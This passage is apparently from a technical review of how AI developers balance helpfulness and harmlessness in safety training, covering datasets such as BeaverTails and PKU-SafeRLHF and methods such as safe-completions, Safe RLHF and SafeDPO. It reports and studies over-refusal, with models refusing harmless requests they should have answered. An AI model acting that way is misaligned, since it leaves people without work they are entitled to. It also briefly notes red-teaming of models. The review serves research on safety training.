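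Adding the helpfulness data fully restored performance on ordinary instructions. On safe prompts that look dangerous, accuracy rose only to 64 percent, compared with 91 percent for models trained on helpfulness data alone. The remaining loss in performance is therefore mostly on safe prompts that neither part of the dataset covers well.

Size also mattered among the SmolLM2 models, where larger models lost less accuracy from training on both parts. Compared with the average of the models trained on one part, accuracy on held-out HH pairs fell by about 6 points for the smallest model, 4 for the next and 1 for the largest. Among the GPT-2 models, the medium-sized one lost least.

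Tanwar and Atanasova also found that about half of the neurons that mattered most for one quality mattered for the other, compared with 30 percent by chance. They then copied the activity of these shared neurons from the single-purpose models into the mixed ones. On safety tasks, activity from the helpfulness models and activity from the harmlessness models tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. This locates the conflict inside the network but doesn't explain its origin, because any data that rewards opposite behaviour could produce it.

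A result from a recent and much larger model also fits the view that part of the conflict comes from limited capacity. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate teacher model trained for safety. Enlarging the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, reduced its over-refusal rate by 48.7 percent and the share of harmful requests it handled correctly by 3.1 percent. This is a single comparison on a preliminary test, but if the goals were responsible for all the over-refusal, a bigger model could hardly have removed nearly half of it while handling harmful requests almost as well.

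The trade-off didn't disappear, though. During reinforcement learning, the final teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent and its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage of training reversed most of the fall in answers and about half of the rise in refusals.

### Rewarding the best safe answer

If the conflict lies partly in what developers reward, changing the reward should reduce it even when the requests stay the same. OpenAI tried this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes the safety training of GPT-5.

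OpenAI trained earlier models, including o3, to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made their behaviour depend heavily on wording. In one example, a user asked for the electrical details needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. o3 gave full calculations when the request was phrased like an engineering problem, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

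Safe-completion training evaluates the model's response instead of the user's request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a reason and suggested alternatives. In one example, a user asks about shoplifting a pair of earbuds while paying for gum. The reply is a refusal that mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up.

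Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model gives the response a safety score s and another gives it a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for instance with a clear explanation and a lawful alternative. With invented scores, the shoplifting responses might come out like this:

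| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A: refusal with explanation and alternatives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: vague tips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C: detailed plan | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A reward for refusing would score the first two responses the same. The product of the two scores rewards the policy for moving from a flat refusal to response A, which is closer to Bai and colleagues' "hostage negotiator". Multiplying the scores makes sense because both have a fixed zero.

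Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't remove the conflict, because only a safety score of zero rules a response out completely. A response that is 20 percent more helpful and 10 percent less safe gets an 8 percent higher reward, so near the border of what is allowed, the policy can still increase its reward by giving up some safety.

OpenAI also changed its definition of harm. Its policy on crime used to depend on whether the user seemed to want advice for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable, but specific instructions are not. If a user states a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse even general information. Some of the old conflict arose because the rule counted harmless information as harmful, and changing the definition removes that part of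 the conflict.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair were similar to o4-mini and had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, but one got refusal training and the other got safe-completion training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a language model graded the answers.

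In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous requests, and by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and by 10 on malicious ones.

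The large gain on malicious requests may reflect more informative refusals. On OpenAI's scale, a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2, and useful alternatives score 3, so a response can gain a point without giving the user any more of what they asked for. OpenAI also graded helpfulness only for responses that had passed the safety check, so the score doesn't cover unsafe answers.

A separate study with human reviewers avoids some of these problems. The study used 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, and three to five people compared each pair of answers. They didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they couldn't apply its new definition of harm.

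| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completion | 90% | 56% |

The helpfulness figures leave out ties. In the controlled pair, the number of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. If the trade-off were inherent in the goals, a large gain in helpfulness should have reduced safety somewhat. Safety instead rose slightly, so the refusal-trained model was giving worse answers than it needed to.

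The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 42.7 percent of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's. A model could lower this percentage just by producing more mild failures, but OpenAI found the same shift towards milder harm across its main set of prompts when it also counted safe answers.

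One exception was malicious requests about illegal activity, where the controlled safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. OpenAI thinks the extra failures were probably minor. But they are what a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness would predict, because part of a useful answer to these requests is also useful for the crime.

### Better prompts and a stubborn trade-off

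Two experiments from 2026 measured both qualities after preference training, and they point in different directions.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the conflict to the prompts. Purely harmful requests leave little room for a helpful answer. When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each such prompt, more than 30 percent got the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling 64 didn't improve the results. Training on these prompts teaches a model to give stock refusals.

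One proposed remedy, MORA, has a language model merge a harmful prompt with an ordinary one. A merged prompt might ask for a leaflet to train shop staff and for a way to get past the tills without paying. The best response helps with the first request and refuses the second, so one preference pair can reward both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Before training, a Llama-3 model had a harmless rate of 47 percent. Standard DPO on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data raised this to 56 percent, and the model's answers beat a reference on 71 percent of ordinary instructions. With MORA, the harmless rate was 97 percent and the win rate was 79 percent. The best rival method achieved nearly the same safety gain, with a harmless rate of 95 percent, but its win rate was only 69 percent.

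These results support the view that better data can reduce the conflict. However, Huang and colleagues tested harmlessness on openly harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones. A model can do well on both by telling the two kinds of request apart, and the scores don't measure how it handles borderline ones. Changing the data can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training on harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful ones led to fewer successful attacks but more refusals of harmless requests.

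In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a trade-off even though the labels hardly conflicted. The agents were models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one task, a user wants a patient's medication dose increased but doesn't say to what. An agent that guesses a dose completes the task but takes a serious risk. An agent that looks up the record and asks for the missing number is safe and still quite helpful.

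Plaut collected 3,888 attempts at such tasks from 27 models and had other models score each attempt separately for safety and helpfulness. The two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and some models, such as GPT-5.1, did well on both. But when Plaut used DPO to train four smaller models on this data, gains in one came with losses in the other. Across all the trained models, the changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward line (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores gave a result on the same line.

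Neither the goals nor the labels can easily explain this, because good strategies existed and the data contained examples of them. DPO may be poor at finding these strategies, or the four models may have been too weak to carry them out. The combined training also used far fewer pairs, which Plaut acknowledges could explain its disappointing result. With one benchmark and one training method, the experiment is too limited to distinguish these causes, but it gives reason not to treat every downward line as proof that the goals conflict.

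### How much is left for the goals

These experiments don't measure how much each cause contributes to the conflict, but they suggest where each one applies. A conflict between the goals explains very little on harmless requests, because answering them does no harm and refusing is a mistake by either standard. The data explains why reward models trained on red-teaming pairs preferred worse answers to ordinary instructions, and model size explains much of the over-refusal that disappeared in the larger Beam teacher.

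Helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict on openly harmful requests, since withholding the shoplifting plan makes the model less helpful to a thief, but most developers gladly accept that. A flat refusal makes the model less helpful than it could safely be, and OpenAI's results suggest that a different reward avoids much of this loss.

The difficult cases are requests that people with good and bad intentions phrase in the same way. A shop owner and a thief may both ask how people shoplift, and a model that receives only the question has to give them the same answer. More training data can't help it determine who is asking. A careful answer can favour the owner, for example by explaining where to put mirrors and which tricks staff should watch for. But some details are useful to both, so the model must either help the thief or withhold useful information from the owner.

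## How can a dataset record harm itself as well as which response is worse?

When a shop owner and a thief ask the same question, developers have to decide which answers are acceptable. A preference pair can't record that decision, so several research groups have collected absolute harm labels, which apply to a single response, alongside or instead of comparisons.

### A safety label and two rankings

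Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built such a dataset partly from Anthropic's released red-teaming transcripts. They took the opening questions, added prompts from a test of Chinese language models, and had Alpaca-7B write several answers to each prompt. They left out the rest of each conversation, so no answer follows an earlier harmful one.

In the first of two stages, annotators judged each question and answer together, using the 14 harm categories that Dai and colleagues adopted for Safe RLHF, and labelled the answer safe only if none applied. A hostile question doesn't make the answer unsafe. For example, an answer that agrees with a bigoted claim is unsafe, but one that rebuts it can be safe.

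In the second stage, annotators ranked the answers to a question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignored law and morality, so a detailed crime plan beat a vague one. Under these instructions, the four shoplifting responses would probably come out like this:

| Response | Safety label | Harmlessness rank | Helpfulness rank |
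|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal with explanation and alternatives | Safe | 1 | 3 |
| D: nonsense | Safe | 2 | 4 |
| B: vague tips | Unsafe | 3 | 2 |
| C: detailed plan | Unsafe | 4 | 1 |

The pairs A–C and B–C, which look the same in the HH dataset, now have different labels. Under the guidelines, a flat refusal also counts as safe but ranks below an answer that gives advice, facts or legal grounds. This gives annotators a reason, which Anthropic's red-teaming workers didn't have, to prefer response A to "I can't answer that".

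The full dataset has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 different answers, or about 3.3 labels per answer, and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two qualities. About 55 percent of the labels mark the answer unsafe and 45 percent mark it safe. The outside audit of the HH dataset gave the safe share as 55 percent, apparently by swapping the two figures.

For the first two weeks, annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in a single pass. The two-stage design replaced this because annotators and researchers disagreed so often about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like that much of the ranking data was unusable. Replacing the one broad question with 14 narrower ones raised agreement by about 15 percent.

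BeaverTails-V, a later dataset, applies the design to questions about images. *SGM* (2025), a paper on making multimodal models less toxic, describes the dataset as having separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, with 9 main categories of harm and 20 narrower ones.

### How serious the harm is

Labeling answers only as safe or unsafe doesn't distinguish advice on skipping a restaurant bill from advice on attacking a bank. PKU-SafeRLHF, by Ji and colleagues, gives each unsafe answer a severity level and uses 19 categories of harm instead of 14.

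| Severity | Who has to deal with the harm | Example from the guide: economic crime |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | The people affected | Leaving a restaurant without paying |
| Moderate | Police, government or other professionals | A false investment scheme that costs its victims a lot of money |
| Severe | National or international bodies | An organised attack on a country's financial system |

The guide draws on film ratings, emergency planning and Anthropic's policy for managing risks from its models. It isn't always clear which level applies. Under the general definition, minor harm doesn't break the law, but the examples of minor harm include leaving without paying and possessing a little marijuana, so an annotator could reasonably put shoplifting in either of the lower two levels.

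The vague tips and the detailed plan would probably get the same severity level, because the levels depend mostly on the scale of the crime and not on how much the answer helps with it. Such ties must be common, since 72.5 percent of the unsafe answers are rated moderate, 14 percent severe and 13.5 percent minor. If the levels of two unsafe answers were independent, they would match in 56 percent of pairs, and answers to the same prompt will match more often than that. The guidelines therefore tell annotators to rank two answers for safety even when their levels are equal. Severity is more useful for comparing across prompts, for instance to give a pair about terrorism more weight in training than a pair about a restaurant bill.

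Annotators labelled roughly half of the answers unsafe, so GPT-4o-mini's labels for a sample of this data were evidently much stricter.

Annotators compared the same pairs of responses in two ways. For dual preferences, they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and for single preferences, they made one overall judgment. Researchers can therefore test whether separating the two judgments matters without changing the responses.

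### One judgment for each rule

Some developers replaced the general question of whether a response is safe with questions about specific rules. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue model with 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice".

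In the red-teaming task, a participant saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then recorded whether Sparrow had done so. The participant was judging a whole conversation, rather than a single response, against a known standard. The researchers trained a rule reward model to predict these judgments. In a separate task, people picked the best of several responses, and the dialogue continued from that one. The researchers trained the preference reward models on these choices. Reinforcement learning then used scores from both kinds of reward model. The final model broke the rule in 8 percent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

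Sparrow's developers needed people to judge every rule. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave most of that work to a language model at OpenAI. They broke the company's instructions for safe behaviour into simple statements that are true or false of a response: it contains a short apology, it criticises the user, it complies with at least part of the request. A grader model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

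reward = score from a helpfulness-only reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The weights w come from ranked sets of machine-written responses. For a request the model should refuse, a set might contain an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a response that complies. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

Rules can fail to separate two harmful responses. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a refusal at 2, vague tips at 3 and a detailed plan at 4, and complying subtracts 5 points. The totals are then 2, −2 and −1. The refusal wins, but the detailed plan beats the vague tips because both break the rule and the plan is more helpful. Giving a negative weight to a further statement about how complete the answer is could restore the right order. Mu and colleagues have such a statement, but somebody has to think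 of including it for each kind of harm.

On a score that combines safety with usefulness, the rule-based model reached 97.1, a model trained only to be helpful reached 95.8, and a model trained on human safety feedback reached 91.7. Adding human safety data lowered the score mainly because it made the model refuse requests it should have answered. The rule-based method depends heavily on the grader, though. The largest grader judged 94 percent of the statements correctly, the next largest 75 percent, and the smallest 44 percent, which is worse than guessing.

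A yes-or-no grade also means very little when the rule doesn't apply to the response. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* used Llama3-70B to judge whether responses followed rules, and some pairings made no sense, such as a rule about protecting animals with a response about cybercrime. Asking for a score between 0 and 1 didn't work well either, because the model nearly always gave 0, 0.5 or 1.

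### How a cost model gets its zero

Safety labels can also supply the zero point that an ordinary reward model lacks. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained one model on the helpfulness comparisons and another, the cost model, on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. A higher cost means a more harmful response, and zero is the border between safe and unsafe.

Write c(y) for the cost of response y, and let s(y) be +1 if annotators labelled the response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. For each pair, the loss is

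loss = −log σ(c(worse) − c(better)) − log σ(s(worse) × c(worse)) − log σ(s(better) × c(better))

The first term is the familiar pairwise loss. The other two, the sign terms, are small when an unsafe response has a positive cost and a safe one has a negative cost.

The sign terms look like an extra classifier bolted on to the loss, but Dai and colleagues show that they follow from the same Bradley-Terry formula. Imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border, with a cost of zero. The probability that people judge y more harmful than y₀ is

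σ(c(y) − c(y₀)) = σ(c(y))

An unsafe label then works like a comparison in which the annotator found y more harmful than y₀, and a safe label like one in which the annotator found y₀ more harmful, which has probability σ(−c(y)). Nobody has to write y₀ or know what it would look like. Each labelled pair gives three comparisons, one between the two responses and one between each response and y₀.

Take the pair of vague tips (B) and detailed plan (C), both labelled unsafe.

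| Cost of B | Cost of C | Pairwise loss | Sign terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.127 | 0.362 | 0.489 |
| −3 | −1 | 0.127 | 4.362 | 4.489 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.127 | 0.008 | 0.135 |

Subtracting 4 from both costs leaves the pairwise loss at 0.127 but raises the sign terms from 0.362 to 4.362, because both harmful responses now have costs that classify them as safe.

When the model trains on this pair, the pairwise term pushes B's cost down because B is the less harmful response, while B's sign term pushes it up. With B's cost at 1 and C's at 3, the downward force is 0.12 and the upward force is 0.27, so the step raises B's cost. If C's cost stayed at 3, the loss would be lowest with B at 1.5, halfway between C and the border at 0, so the model learns to score B as less harmful than C but still harmful.

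In the third row, raising both costs keeps lowering the loss, though by less and less, so this pair doesn't determine how far above zero the costs should be. Other pairs limit them, because the same network also has to give negative costs to safe responses with similar wording. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also added a small penalty on large scores.

A shared boundary at zero helps when nobody compared refusals with harmful answers. One label pushes the cost of a refusal to help with burglary below zero, whatever response it was paired with, and another pushes the cost of shoplifting tips above zero. If the data contains no refusal of the shoplifting request, the network still has to extrapolate to one, but the labels on other refusals show that such responses usually have a lower cost than the tips.

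Ji and colleagues tested whether the cost model they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF separates safe from unsafe answers at the right point. People graded answers from several models, including some that had not supplied training data, on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe. The cost crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, matching the boundary on that scale. The loss printed in the paper contains only the sign terms, although the text describes them as an addition to the pairwise loss, so the formula is probably incomplete.

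### A penalty that adjusts itself

With a meaningful zero, developers can set a limit on harm instead of trading it against helpfulness at a fixed rate. Dai and colleagues wanted the policy to be as helpful as possible while no response had a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every response, so they limited the average:

maximise the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

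The number d sets a safety margin. To enforce the limit, the policy trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, where the multiplier λ changes during training:

log λ(new) = log λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

If responses are too harmful on average, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. If they are safer than required, λ falls and training can give more weight to helpfulness. In the first round, λ started at 1, d was 0 and α was 0.01. With an average cost of 2, one update would raise λ to 1.02, and about 25 updates at that cost would raise it to 2.

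Suppose the detailed plan has a helpfulness reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while the thoughtful refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At λ = 0.5 the plan scores 2.5 and the refusal 2, so training favours the plan. At λ = 1 the plan scores 1 and the refusal 3. The two scores are equal at λ = 0.6. If the policy gives too many plans, λ rises above 0.6 and training favours the refusal.

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. Three refusals with a cost of −2 and one plan with a cost of 3 average −0.75, which satisfies a limit of zero even though a quarter of the responses are harmful. Dai and colleagues set d to 3 in the second and third rounds, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. This stricter limit makes harmful responses harder to offset but doesn't rule them out.

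### What the experiments found

Human evaluators found the model from the third round much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, and it also gave far fewer harmful responses. Its Elo score was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to beating Alpaca-7B about 89 and 80 percent of the time. BeaverTails includes a case very close to the running example. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, Alpaca-7B gave a plan, while the model trained with Safe RLHF replied that stealing is illegal and can have serious consequences.

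The fall in harmful responses from 53 to about 2 percent reflects everything that changed over the three rounds, including new responses, new labels and new attacks by the research team. Dai and colleagues didn't run three rounds with ordinary preference pairs for comparison, so we have to look at their smaller experiments to see what the labels and the cost model contributed.

Annotators can agree more often when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. In one study, they agreed with one another 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, but only 61.65 percent when they gave one overall preference. The researchers approved at least 90 percent of the work they sampled when the judgments were separate, and less than 80 percent when they were combined. It makes sense that people find it harder to agree when each has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness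 against harm. But the advantage isn't consistent. In BeaverTails, where annotators also ranked the two qualities separately, agreement was only 62.39 percent for helpfulness and 60.91 percent for harmlessness, about the same as for the single preference.

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues also compared training methods. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat Alpaca-7B.

| Training signal | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
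|---|---|---|
| Reward model and cost model (Safe RLHF) | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Reward model and 14 harm classifiers, highest probability | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Reward model and 14 harm classifiers, average probability | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| One overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| HH dataset | 64.93% | 66.21% |

The classifiers had the harm labels but no comparisons, and they did worst on harmlessness. Averaging their scores is a poor measure of severity, since an answer that falls into three harm categories isn't necessarily worse than one that falls into one. Similarly, when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a single safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. Both results fit Jiang and colleagues' later finding that safety classifiers are bad at ranking responses by severity.

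The models trained on the HH dataset often refused to answer or left out detail. This result has several possible causes, because the HH dataset also has different prompts, longer conversations and responses written by different models. The comparison with one overall preference has fewer such differences, but Safe RLHF also changes the training algorithm, so we can't attribute the whole 20-point gap in helpfulness to the separate judgments.

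Dai and colleagues then tested whether the self-adjusting multiplier worked better than a fixed weight. They multiplied the cost by a fixed weight and subtracted it from the reward, trying seven weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more, or of 0.5 or less, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. In principle, once λ settles at some value, the policy maximises the same quantity as it would with that fixed weight. The advantage must therefore come from changing the weight during training, or from finding a value that the seven trials missed.

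The cost model was good at telling safe responses from unsafe ones, though less so after the first round. The sign of its score matched the safety label for 95.62 percent of responses in the first round, 84.54 percent in the second and 85.88 percent in the third. By the third round, only about 11 percent of the responses in the preference data were unsafe. If the test responses had the same mix, a model that labelled every response safe would have been right about 89 percent of the time. The cost model's accuracy at ranking pairs stayed at around 75 percent in all three rounds.

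PKU-SafeRLHF offers the closest test of single against dual preferences. Ji and colleagues trained three versions of Alpaca, based on successive generations of Meta's Llama models, and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from. Each cell gives the helpfulness figure, then the harmlessness figure.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, dual | PKU-SafeRLHF, single | PKU-SafeRLHF, dual |
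|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8%, 83.7% | 81.4%, 86.1% | 87.3%, 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7%, 63.8% | 84.3%, 88.6% | 87.4%, 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9%, 77.1% | 82.5%, 86.8% | 87.8%, 92.5% |

Models trained on dual preferences beat those trained on single preferences in all six comparisons, though the lead on harmlessness was only 0.4 points for Alpaca1. The algorithm is again a confound, since the single-preference models used ordinary RLHF and the dual-preference models used Safe RLHF. Models trained on the newer dataset with single preferences also beat those trained on BeaverTails with dual preferences every time. Better prompts, responses and annotation therefore seem to matter at least as much as recording two judgments instead of one.

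All these experiments used single questions instead of conversations, and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with only basic instruction training. They show that labels and a cost model can make a weak, compliant model much safer. A current model already refuses most harmful requests like these, and its remaining failures are likely to be subtler than a plan for robbing a grocery store.

### Are harm labels stable?

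An absolute safety label depends on the annotator's general strictness, which cancels out in a comparison because the same person judges both responses. A strict annotator and a lenient one may both rank the detailed plan below the vague tips, yet only the strict one may call the tips unsafe.

The effect on a cost model is easy to calculate. If a share p of annotators call a response unsafe, the sign terms alone would settle at a cost of

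c = log(p / (1 − p))

If 60 percent of annotators call the response unsafe, its cost is 0.41. If a slightly more lenient group judges it and only 45 percent call it unsafe, the cost is −0.20, which counts as safe. A cost of zero means that half of the annotators object, so a different group could put the boundary between safe and unsafe somewhere else.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such judgments may not be stable even within one person. They compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. Across all ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7 percent differed by more than 30 points.

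Ghafouri and colleagues found that this sort of error leans toward lower harm ratings, so averaging over many annotators may not remove it. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Simple screening wouldn't find these people in advance, since their demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or nothing of their inconsistency.

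These results are a serious warning against treating a harm score as a measurement, but they are less damaging for yes-or-no labels on responses. Although a rating that falls from 95 to 60 counts as a large inconsistency, the same person might well have said "harmful" both times. The figure of 16.7 percent rests on only three pairs of equivalent prompts, and about 71 percent of the ratings agreed to within 15 points. The reactor case may also have another explanation, since the second request mentions maximising power output and someone who knows little about reactors might not have realised it was dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

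Comparisons are not clearly more reliable either. BeaverTails measured agreement on the same answers and found that different annotators gave the same safety label 81.68 percent of the time but agreed on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time on either task, so agreement was about 63 percent of the way from chance to perfect for labels and about 22 percent for rankings. Ranking agreement was low even though the rules require annotators to rank a safe answer above an unsafe one. Most of the disagreement is presumably about pairs with the same label, including pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

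### Rules, severity guides and experts

Disagreement between groups is harder to fix than carelessness. In the early weeks of BeaverTails, crowdworkers and researchers disagreed over how to answer questions about marijuana legalisation and gun control, and over whether a false answer is harmful. Mu and colleagues saw a different kind of bias in the ranking of responses to people at risk of self-harm. Some annotators favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

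The usual remedy is clearer rules. BeaverTails counts a false answer as harmful only if the error concerns safety, law or ethics. Under this rule, a wrong answer about how much salt one can eat is harmful, but a wrong account of a foreign election is safe. The 15 percent gain from the two-stage design suggests that such rules make annotators more consistent.

Consistent labels can still be wrong or one-sided. The BeaverTails guide treats strong opinions on political topics as unsafe and asks for neutral answers about governments. Two annotators who follow it will agree, but someone who thinks a government deserves blunt criticism would reject the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated questions can't detect this problem, since a person with an unusual understanding of "harmful" may apply it consistently. The BeaverTails annotators, of whom there were about 70, also had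 similar cultural backgrounds, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. High agreement within such a group is weak evidence that other people would agree with its labels.

A severity guide helps with borderline cases by letting an annotator label something harmful without rating it as severe as terrorism. But a classifier trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF severity levels had trouble with these cases. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93 percent accuracy, but recognised only 47 percent of the answers with minor harm, compared with 85 percent of those with moderate harm. Minor harm is the rarest level and the closest to the border between safe and unsafe, so some of these errors probably come from inconsistent labels.

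For PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators saw a suggested label and an explanation from GPT-4 before making their own decision. Agreement between groups, from crowdworkers to researchers, was between 84 and 88 percent. That is higher than in BeaverTails, but people who have read the same suggestion are not judging independently, so part of the agreement may reflect GPT-4's influence.

Expert annotators are the best solution for cases like the reactor prompts, which are hard to judge without specialist knowledge. DeepMind consulted a lawyer when writing Sparrow's rules on legal, financial and medical advice, and Ji and colleagues say that extending their dataset to medicine, law and finance would require specialists. But experts are expensive, and they have no special authority on whether a joke about a religion is harmful. It would be more honest to keep the individual labels for such questions than to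 reduce them to a majority verdict. BeaverTails, with more than three labels per answer, already has the data to do this. Repeating a small share of the questions in different words, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would also let developers estimate how much of the disagreement comes from individual annotators answering inconsistently rather than from differences between annotators.

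## Should pairs with two harmful responses be kept, reversed or dropped?

Once annotators have labelled each response safe or unsafe, developers can treat pairs with two harmful responses differently from pairs with only one. They can keep a pair with two harmful responses as an ordinary comparison, drop it, or add a safe response to it. Reversing a pair only makes sense if one response is safe and the harmful one is preferred. This seldom happens in red-teaming data, where workers mark the more harmful response. It happens often when annotators judge helpfulness, because a detailed shoplifting plan answers the question better than a refusal.

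### A rule for every pair

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from helpfulness preferences and use the safety labels to correct them before running DPO:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If only the preferred response is unsafe, reverse the pair.
- If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

The four shoplifting responses make six pairs. As before, the detailed plan (C) ranks highest for helpfulness, followed by the vague tips (B), the thoughtful refusal (A) and the nonsense (D).

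| Pair | More helpful | After applying the rule | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | A | A over D | No |
| A and B | B | A over B (reversed) | Yes |
| A and C | C | A over C (reversed) | Yes |
| D and B | B | D over B (reversed) | Yes |
| D and C | C | D over C (reversed) | Yes |
| B and C | C | Dropped | – |

Only the first pair teaches the model that a thoughtful refusal is better than nonsense. The case for dropping the last pair depends on which response was originally preferred. Here it was the detailed plan, so keeping the pair would train the model to write better plans for stealing. In the HH dataset, the vague tips are preferred instead, which makes the case for dropping the pair much weaker.

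The margin in the last column is a number Δ that Kim and colleagues subtract inside the DPO loss when a safe response beats an unsafe one. If g is the gap in reward that DPO computes between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(g − Δ)

The main experiments use β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. At the start of training, this margin roughly doubles the push on a mixed pair. Without a margin, the push fades once the safe response's reward is a few points above the unsafe one's. With Δ at 10, it stays near full strength until the gap approaches 10 points, which at this β means multiplying the odds of the safe response by about e¹⁰⁰.

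### Why the order of two harmful responses drops out

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Kim and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, that the policy never gives a response with a cost above zero. Their derivation has four steps:

1. Give every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity and leave the rewards of safe responses unchanged.
2. Put these rewards into the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β). For an unsafe response this factor is zero, so the best policy never produces one.
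3. Convert the rewards back into preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. A safe response now beats an unsafe one with probability 1, however helpful the unsafe one is, so mixed pairs must have the safe response on top. Pairs of safe responses stay as they were.
4. For two unsafe responses, the difference is minus infinity minus minus infinity, which has no defined value. Kim and colleagues treat such pairs as lying outside the data that the new rewards would generate, so dropping them doesn't change the objective.

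Suppose the starting model gives A 15 percent of the time, D 5 percent, B 50 percent and C 30 percent. If A has a reward of 2, D has a reward of 0 and β is 1, the best policy gives A 96 percent of the time and D 4 percent. The rewards of B and C don't affect this result, so it doesn't matter which is better.

The derivation assumes that the starting model gives a safe response to every prompt with at least some fixed probability δ. Without any safe response, the best policy would have nothing left to choose from. Kim and colleagues consider the assumption mild, since a refusal is always possible. Their proof also implies that δ can be tiny. If a finite penalty P replaces minus infinity, the share of unsafe responses stays below ε whenever

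P ≥ (highest reward − lowest reward) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − ε)/ε)

If rewards span 10 points, β is 0.1 and the target is one unsafe response in a thousand, the required penalty is 11.2 when the starting model responds safely 1 percent of the time, and only 12.1 when it does so one time in a million.

But this describes a perfectly trained policy, and real training falls short of that. The starting model in the example gives the tips or the plan 80 percent of the time. Which of the two ranks higher therefore matters early in training, and still matters later on any prompt where training fails to remove both.

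### What dropping contributes

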